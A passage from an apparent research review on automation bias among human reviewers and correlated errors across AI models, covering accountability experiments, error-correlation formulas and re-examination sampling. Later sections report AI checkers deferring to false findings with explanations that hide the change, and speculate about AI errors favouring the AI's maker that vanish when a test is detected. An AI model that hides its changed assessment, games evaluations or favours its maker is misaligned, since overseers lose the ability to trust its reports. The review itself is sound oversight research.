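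An office could also test the effects of AI and quotas separately, using files with problems it already knew about. Some teams would work without AI, some would use AI and keep their old hours, and some would use AI under a higher quota. If teams with AI found more problems than teams without it when they kept their old hours, but fewer under the higher quota, the quota would be the cause. If they found fewer even with their old hours, giving reviewers back the time that AI saves would not be enough to correct this.

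## Whether holding reviewers accountable reduces deference

A manager who can't lower reviewers' quotas can still give them more reason to catch errors by making them answer for their decisions. In an experiment on students, this reduced automation bias. It made no clear difference among professional pilots, who are probably a better guide to how auditors and inspectors would react. Accountability also gives people a reason to choose whichever decision is easiest to defend, which may mean following the tool or ignoring it.

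### Students who had to justify their performance

Accountability means having to explain one's decisions to someone who may judge them. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested its effect on automation bias, again using simulated flights and an imperfect automated aid. Participants had to justify both their strategies and their results, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006). Accountability reduced omission and commission errors and improved overall task performance.

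Automation bias fell when participants were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task. An office that questions examiners only about late files may therefore speed up their work without reducing the number of errors they miss.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) reports a similar result with 52 undergraduates who searched for targets in a simulated combat task. The students used an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance.

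Telling people to check the aid seems to reduce deference much less than making them explain themselves. In another experiment from Skitka's report to NASA, 144 students flew simulated flights, some alone and some in pairs, with six chances to follow a wrong instruction from the aid. Students who had learned that they could verify its instructions followed an average of 3.84 wrong ones. Those who had learned that they must verify them followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference.

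The only thing that helped was teaching students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. This group followed 2.59 wrong instructions, about a third fewer than those with the ordinary training, but missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, although both students were responsible for monitoring the instruments. (The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so this was a fairly distracted colleague.)

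In most of this research, the person demanding an explanation was nearby. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores, but not clearly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. This suggests that accountability can change behaviour even when the person demanding an explanation is not nearby. However, people who think nobody is recording them are an unusual comparison group, and the game did not test whether players noticed an error by the automated partner.

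### Pilots who felt accountable

Skitka and Mosier's group also tested professional pilots in a simulator of a modern cockpit with electronic displays, using scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Imposing accountability on the pilots did not significantly affect their performance.

The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, similarly report that people in a simulated cockpit who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were less prone to automation bias.

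The finding about felt accountability is a correlation, because the researchers could decide which pilots had to justify themselves but not which ones felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and double-check the automation more often, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might not make him check more. Pilots may also have reported feeling more accountable because they knew they had checked carefully. The researchers made this comparison after the main test found no effect, so the finding is more likely to be a coincidence than the result of a planned test would be.

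The experiment may have missed a modest benefit, so its main result doesn't prove that accountability is useless to professionals. But accountability would understandably help students more, because a psychology student in a flight simulator normally answers to nobody. A pilot already answers to an airline, a regulator and the passengers, and an experimenter adds little to that. A financial auditor likewise answers to a partner who reviews the file and a regulator who may inspect it, so telling the auditor to expect questions about an AI finding is probably more like the pilots' situation than the students'.

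Accountable professionals may also give unreliable explanations. When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they often "remembered" seeing signs that they expected but that had not been there. An auditor could likewise sincerely misremember the contract as supporting the AI's finding. A firm that wants to know whether its auditors check AI output should therefore ask them and also look at which documents they opened.

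### Telling people they are responsible

Offices often do no more than remind reviewers that the final decision is theirs. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested such a reminder in a hiring experiment. Participants picked job applicants using an AI dashboard that analysed the applicants' data and displayed the results. Some participants received only general information about the system. Others also learned either that it could make errors or that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers measured how intensively each participant checked the information behind the recommendations.

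Participants who knew about possible errors checked more, but those who knew they were responsible did not, which surprised the researchers. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and people who are good at choosing applicants may also be more thorough. The participants who had learned about errors also thought more highly of their own decisions, which is a risk if the extra checking finds few errors.

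The reminder may have failed because it was about responsibility rather than accountability. *Check the box!* defines responsibility as the duty to do a task and accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision. A tax official is responsible for a file from the moment it arrives, but is accountable only if someone may ask them to justify their decision. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the student flight experiment, where participants had to justify what they did. But it is evidence against a common and easy remedy, an on-screen reminder that officials remain responsible for the outcome.

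Kupfer and colleagues also discuss diffusion of responsibility as a reason people might need such reminders. People who share a task unconsciously leave some of the responsibility to the others, and may do the same with a machine. Skitka's first flight experiment shows some sign of this. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered the question after the flights, so students who had relied heavily on the aid may just have been describing what they had done.

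Reviewers might also feel more responsible when they work with AI, because they can't share the blame with software as easily as with a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people take more responsibility for a bad outcome when their teammate is an AI. In its test, participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI or a colleague and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. Even if the proposal is right, feeling more responsible may not reduce overreliance, because a loan officer can accept the blame for a bad loan without having checked the application any more carefully.

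### Explaining a valuation to a lender

For reviewers who produce numbers, the closest evidence comes from an experiment by Aghazadeh and colleagues on valuing a house. Participants imagined that they owned the house and saw photographs, its size and location, and the prices of similar properties. They estimated its value, received advice from either a web-based algorithm called eValEstate or an estate agent called Val Jones, and gave a final estimate. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice.

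Half of the participants needed the value to decide whether to sell, which the researchers call an operating decision. The others had to report it on an application for a small business loan. Aghazadeh and colleagues expected the reporting decision to create more pressure to justify the value, because an outsider would review it. Some participants in each group also learned that their adviser had a high but imperfect accuracy rate.

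When people did not know the algorithm's accuracy rate, they gave the algorithm more weight when reporting the value than when deciding whether to sell. Pressure to justify a figure can therefore increase reliance on an algorithm. But learning the accuracy rate increased their reliance less when they were reporting the value than when they were deciding whether to sell.

Both results make sense if people were thinking about what the lender would accept. "The computer calculated it" sounds objective, so it is a good answer until the lender learns that the computer is sometimes wrong. In another experiment on the reporting task, Aghazadeh and colleagues gave some people the goal of being objective and others the goal of being accurate. Those aiming for objectivity preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly. An auditor who mainly wants to appear unbiased might similarly adopt an AI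 estimate without believing it is the best one.

However, the participants were members of the public, and no real lender questioned them. Selling a house and applying for a loan also differ in more than accountability, since an applicant may want a high valuation to get the loan. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of the estimate's purpose on reliance than for an effect of accountability. The weight of advice also does not show whether people under pressure to justify themselves were better at spotting bad advice.

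Aghazadeh and colleagues cite research from 1995 in which auditors who expected a review justified their conclusions more thoroughly than those who did not. A thorough justification is useful to the partner who reads it, but auditors can also write one for a wrong conclusion.

### What jurors blame auditors for

An auditor may have to justify a decision to a jury. In *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, a study of auditors' legal liability, mock jurors were more likely to find negligence when AI performed an audit procedure than when human auditors did. The difference was greater for complex procedures. The analysis suggests that jurors trusted the audit less when AI had done the work.

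Auditors who expect such verdicts have a reason to avoid AI, especially for complex work, or to have a person redo its work. This might explain some of the caution in the loan-loss experiment, where following a human specialist would have been easier to defend in court. If the AI is more accurate than the specialist, that caution protects the auditor but harms the investors who rely on the accounts.

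But the jurors compared an audit done by AI with one done by people. They did not judge an auditor who had dismissed a correct AI warning. If a company collapses and its audit file contains such a warning, the investors' lawyer will show it to the jury. An auditor may therefore prefer not to use the tool, but feel obliged to follow it once its output is in the file. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment felt a similar obligation when the AI made false marks.

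Officials may also rely too much on algorithms because they expect the public to punish them for departing from the advice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested this concern in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, using two survey experiments about judges who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's advice. The results did not support the predicted pattern of blame. This is mildly reassuring, although a tax official's career depends much more on a supervisor than on public opinion.

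### Judging the process or the outcome

Process accountability requires reviewers to justify how they reached a decision, while outcome accountability considers only the result. In *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on judgement under accountability in general, Sluga asks which produces more accurate judgements. The student flight experiment can't show this for automated advice, because participants had to justify both their strategies and their results.

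The closest recent test of outcome accountability with AI used money instead of an interview. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes gave faulty advice. Half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% for the others.

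That is a large improvement, though they still failed to reject more than half of the faulty advice. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the bonus. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus without such feedback had no meaningful effect, so the feedback may have mattered more. If so, the result is hard to reproduce in an office, because puzzles have known answers, while bank and patent examiners may never learn whether they were right.

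Outcome accountability also punishes only the mistakes that are discovered, and which mistakes are discovered depends on the job. It encourages tax officials to rely too little on AI tools, because taxpayers appeal wrong findings but not dropped cases. It encourages patent examiners to accept an AI search that finds no close prior art, because a wrong grant is harder to discover than a wrong rejection.

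Process accountability avoids this problem, because a supervisor can ask what the examiner searched for without knowing whether there was anything to find. But reviewers can learn to produce the right paperwork. If an auditor can satisfy the firm by writing "AI output reviewed and considered reasonable" in every file, the process will be well documented, but the auditor may not check any more than before.

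Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of process and outcome accountability among professional reviewers using AI. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), a preregistered experiment due to run until December 2027, should help answer a related question. It varies people's trust in an AI forecasting tool and their accountability for its errors to see how each affects their reliance on it.

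### More effort, but no more skill or time

Psychologists expect accountability to work by making people consider more information more carefully. That was enough in the flight simulation, where students only had to look at the instruments. But reviewers often face errors they can't find just by looking, like the figures that broke the rules in the emissions experiment. Finding those errors requires understanding the rules, which reviewers won't learn just from expecting an interview.

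In the checking-cost formula, accountability raises L, the reviewer's loss from a missed error, but doesn't change how likely a check is to reveal the error or how long the check takes. If 2% of findings are wrong and checks reveal 80% of errors, L would have to rise from 300 minutes to 1,250 before a 20-minute check was worthwhile. For a reviewer whose checks reveal only 10% of errors, L would have to reach 10,000 minutes.

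Cummings gives an extreme example of people with formal control but little chance to use it. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Its operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, used displays that were confusing and often incorrect, and lacked training in a very complex system. Questioning them more severely afterwards would not have given the next crew more time to decide.

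Accountability also affects which mistake people prefer to make. Suppose an official receives 10 units of blame for accepting a wrong AI finding and 2 for rejecting a right one. To minimize expected blame, the official should accept only findings with more than an 83% chance of being right. If the office reverses the penalties, perhaps because it treats following the approved tool as an excuse, the official should accept any finding with more than a 17% chance of being right. Under the reversed penalties, a conscientious official could conclude after close review that a finding was probably wrong and still accept it.

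Unequal penalties can be justified. An office that considers a false fraud accusation much worse than a missed underpayment should want its officials to demand strong evidence before making an accusation. But an office can also create unequal penalties by accident, for example by requiring a written reason only for overrides.

According to Wilkins, a review by Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience's views. Reviewers who know those views can tailor their decisions to them. Officials usually know what their managers think of an AI tool, especially if the managers have just spent a large part of the budget on it. If those managers favor the tool, having to explain an override to them could increase deference.

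These findings suggest that an office could instead tell reviewers in advance that it will pick 10% of their decisions at random, both acceptances and overrides, and ask them to explain each one fully to a colleague with no stake in the tool. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI tools. If an explanation takes 15 minutes, this would take 150 minutes per 100 decisions, compared with 1,500 for explaining all of them. The office would also have to allow time for the checks it expects reviewers to describe, or they would become the scapegoats Green warns about.

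## When many reviewers rely on the same AI

Correlated deference means that many reviewers accept the same AI error because they rely on the same or similar tools. If an auditor, a partner and a regulator all use software that makes the same mistake, the error can pass every check. There is good evidence that different AI models share many of their errors, but much weaker evidence that the people who use them come to share those errors, and one hospital experiment found the opposite.

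### How one error could pass every check

The argument runs as follows:

1. Many reviewers use the same AI tool.
2. The tool makes systematic errors, so it gets the same kind of case wrong again and again.
3. Reviewers tend to accept these errors.
4. The people or programs that check the reviewers' work use the same tool or a similar one.
5. The error therefore passes every check, and there is no disagreement to reveal it.

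Suppose an audit firm's AI tool reads lease contracts but always overlooks one kind of renewal option, so it understates what clients owe. A junior auditor accepts the figure. The manager reviews the file using a summary from the same tool, and the firm's quality reviewers run a checking program built on the same language model. None of them catches the error, and the same thing happens at every client with such a lease.

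Shared tools are easy to find within a single office. Patent examiners at one office have the same AI search tool, and a tax office may score every return with one model. Separate offices share less, though many bank supervisors use the same AI provider as the banks they supervise.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong findings. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. More generally, if each misses a share m,

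share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same findings. For 1,000 wrong findings and m = 0.2:

| Correlation (r) | Both miss | Only one catches it | Both catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 320 | 640 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 240 | 680 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 160 | 720 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 800 |

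A correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers' errors triples the number of errors that get past both of them and halves the number of disagreements. An office that treats disagreement as a warning sign would mistakenly conclude that its work had become more reliable.

Reviewers who use the same AI tool can make correlated errors without talking to each other. Suppose the tool produces 1,000 wrong findings, every reviewer misses the same 100, and each independently misses one in nine of the other 900. Each reviewer then misses about 200 in total, and any two reviewers both miss about 111, a correlation of 0.44 between their misses.

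A tool that makes every reviewer more accurate can still cause an office to miss more errors if it makes reviewers miss the same ones. If it cuts each of two reviewers' miss rates from 20% to 10% but raises the correlation between their misses from 0 to 0.5, the share of errors that both miss rises from 4% to 5.5%.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove a related result about hiring. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second has to take the algorithm's second choice. It might have done better with its own ranking, because the top choice of an independent ranking is often a better candidate than the second choice of a shared one.

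Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each of two firms gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. This loss can occur without a crisis or a sudden change that makes the algorithm fail.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), by contrast, calculates the most that a hiring market can lose when firms share advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. Neither result applies directly to reviewers, who don't compete for files. Reviewers who share a tool lose an independent second look at the same file.

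### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Buying the second tool from a different company probably does less to keep an office's checks independent than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

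More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An office that compared the two models' answers would almost never have seen them disagree on those questions.

The pattern is even stronger in a test closer to reviewers' work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so even when the majority was wrong, at least one model usually disagreed. An office could send disputed cases to a person instead of counting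 votes, though with 15 models it might have to send a great many.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would have been expected if their errors were independent. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

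A standard formula from survey research converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. With n judges and an average correlation of r between their errors,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The nine models in Kohli's panel had an error correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. Adding more equally correlated models could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

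Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes.

Newer models still seem to make the same errors as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

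A weaker model may be a more independent checker. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of much smaller ones. Six leading models averaged 89% accuracy, and the small ones 66%. At those rates, a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8% of the pairs, slightly fewer than the 5.5% for two leading models. But they would disagree on about 35% of the pairs instead of 11%, and a person would have to settle each disagreement.

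### Whether people who share a tool err alike

Errors that models share do much less damage if people reject them, but acceptance rates vary widely with the kind of error. In the emissions experiment, participants missed 69% of the figures that broke the task's rules and 18% of wrong digits. If two such reviewers' misses were unrelated, both would still miss 48% of the rule-breaking figures, but only about 3% of the wrong digits.

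The strongest evidence against the argument comes from a teaching hospital in China. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had medical trainees diagnose lung cancer from 30 scans, 25 of which an AI system got right. Trainees who had the AI while they worked were right 75.5% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who never had it.

The trainees with the AI also overlapped less in which scans they got wrong. For each mistake a trainee made, the researchers counted how many of the other 83 people in the group had got the same scan wrong. The average was 47.1 without the AI and 25.7 with it. If the mistakes had fallen on scans at random, the averages would have been about 27 and 20, so greater accuracy alone does not explain the drop.

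Two things probably explain this. Without the AI, the trainees seem to have shared the same misunderstandings, and the AI corrected some of them. When the AI was wrong, trainees who had it still gave a different diagnosis about two-thirds of the time, so its errors did not spread to everyone. However, the AI was wrong on only five scans, and other errors might have been much more persuasive.

A study of forecasters also did not find that the models' errors had spread to people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) first compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. This probably overstates how alike the models are, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

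Spiro then looked at 179 questions on a public forecasting site that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. People's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected from people learning the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The site's forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

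Some evidence supports the argument. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research on people who label text, which found that their errors were more systematic when they corrected a computer's suggestions and more random when they worked alone. They also warn that agreement between people who saw the same suggestions can make their work look better than it is.

### AI reviewers that accept false findings

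The second check may itself be an AI system. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with models that look for security flaws in code. They gave the models notes from a conventional analysis program, but falsified some of the notes. Some false notes indicated that a missing safeguard was present, and others that an existing safeguard was missing.

The false assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it. In a tax office, an AI reviewer that behaved like this would catch many false accusations but pass many returns that another tool had wrongly cleared.

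Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it verified each note separately and was then shown the notes that had failed. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

AI reviewers may also defer to people. In a small pilot, Roy and colleagues had models answer questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned a correct answer in only one of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, but in ten of 13 when it came as a statement from a radiologist. (The two findings also reached the model in different ways, so the radiologist's authority may not be the whole explanation.)

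The models' written reasons rarely mentioned any conflict with the false finding. In one case, Claude first described the diaphragm's curve as normal, then reported that the curve was gone. If a radiologist accepts a tool's error and signs the report, an AI checker might accept the error because it appears to be a person's finding, even though it would have questioned the same finding from a tool. Its explanation would not show that it had changed its assessment.

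Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, found similar deference in simulated audits. AI agents played senior associates who estimated figures such as a company's allowance for unpaid bills. Someone then told them, without giving new evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low. The agents changed their estimates when this person was the partner in charge, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm, but mostly not when it was the client's finance chief.

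Their resistance to the client is reassuring. But if the partner's objection comes from another AI tool's mistake, the agent may adopt the mistake without seeing any evidence for it. Wang's cases had no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the agents yield but not how often yielding makes them wrong. None of these studies traced an error from an AI tool to a person and then to an AI checker, so it is unknown how often an error would get past both.

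### Blind spots that people already share

Auditors sit the same exams and learn from the same manuals, so they tend to miss the same things even without AI. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared skin specialists with AI models on the same images and found that the specialists were more likely than the models to all be right or all be wrong about an image. Kohli estimated that groups of people were about twice as independent as his models, but those people were judging everyday sentences and shared no professional training.

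If reviewers already tend to miss the same errors, a shared AI tool can reduce the number that both miss. Suppose two reviewers without AI each miss 20% of errors, with a correlation of 0.4 between their misses. They both miss the same 10.4% of errors. A tool that cuts each reviewer's miss rate to 10% but raises the correlation to 0.5 lowers that share to 5.5%. Had the reviewers been fully independent without the tool, the share would have started at 4%, and the same tool would have raised it. Whether a shared tool is dangerous therefore depends on how often reviewers miss the same errors without it, which few offices are likely to know.

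A shared tool may still change who suffers from the errors. Toups and colleagues found that the models were more likely to all agree, rightly or wrongly, on images of darker skin, while the specialists' agreement did not vary with skin tone.

### Fixing a shared error once

One advantage of a shared tool is that correcting one program is much easier than retraining thousands of officials. Once an office knows what its tool gets wrong, the supplier can fix it for everyone, and the office can search its records for the affected files. But somebody has to discover the error first. The Dutch benefits model used nationality for at least two and a half years before the office removed that factor.

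Improving an AI system also doesn't necessarily fix the errors that matter most here, the ones every system makes. Toups and colleagues followed commercial AI systems that recognised speech, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. When one system improved, only about 10% of the cases it newly got right were ones that all its competitors had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

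Reviewers who override the tool can help stop a repeated error, and the repetition gives them many chances to catch it. If an error appears in 1,000 files and reviewers independently catch it only 0.5% of the time, there is a 99% chance that it is caught at least once. But correcting one file leaves the error in the other 999. So the office has to record why reviewers override the tool and look for the same reason across files. Even then it will learn little about omission errors, because reviewers can't override a warning that never appeared.

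### Checking 300 cases without the tool

The most direct way to find a shared error is to have people re-examine a random sample of cases without the tool. If an error affects a share p of all cases, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one instance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error affects 1% of cases, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. A large tax authority needs about the same sample as a small one. At ten hours a case, 300 cases would take 3,000 hours, which is less than a year's work for two full-time staff.

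Even independent re-examiners may still miss the error. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used data from ten earlier sets of experiments to compare two ways of combining people with AI. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

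Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall, but they were less accurate when the AI was wrong. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time. Some cases seem to be hard for both people and AI, so a person without the tool may repeat its mistake.

Imperfect recognition makes the necessary sample larger. The table uses the 47% as a rough guide, along with the 31% of rule-breaking figures that participants caught in the emissions experiment:

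| Share of cases with the error | Share of instances that re-examiners recognise | Chance that 300 cases reveal it | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% | about 300 |
| 1% | 47% | 76% | about 640 |
| 1% | 31% | 61% | about 970 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% | about 3,000 |

An office could improve these odds by giving the re-examiners more time than usual and choosing people who know the rules well. They should not see the tool's output or the original decision. The sample also has to include cases the tool cleared, or it will reveal only false alarms.

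How the re-examiners learned their job may matter. In the hospital experiment, some trainees studied examples that the AI had marked up and then worked without it. Committees of three such trainees were 6.4 percentage points less accurate than they would have been if their errors had been independent. The shortfall was 5.1 points for trainees who had never used the AI. Junior staff who train with the tool may therefore still share some errors after their office switches it off.

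Measuring how often reviewers agree is a poor substitute for re-examination. In one test, Hossain and colleagues altered the data so that a group of AI judges failed together. The panel then appeared more independent, with its calculated number of effective votes rising from 3.4 to 6.0, but its majority decisions became less reliable.

### If the errors favour the AI or its maker

All of this assumes the errors are accidental. Errors that favour the AI system or its maker would be harder to find, because they could be confined to the few cases where the maker has an interest, such as a safety review of its own products. A random sample of 300 would probably contain none of these cases. The errors would also all favour the same party, and they might disappear whenever the system detected a test. Favouritism can also occur without intent. Goel and colleagues found that a model from Alibaba's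 Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Meta model that was more accurate on the same questions. A maker that benefits from an error also has less reason to fix it. An office would need to re-examine every case in which the maker has an interest, using people and tools unconnected to the maker, and prevent the system from detecting which cases those are.
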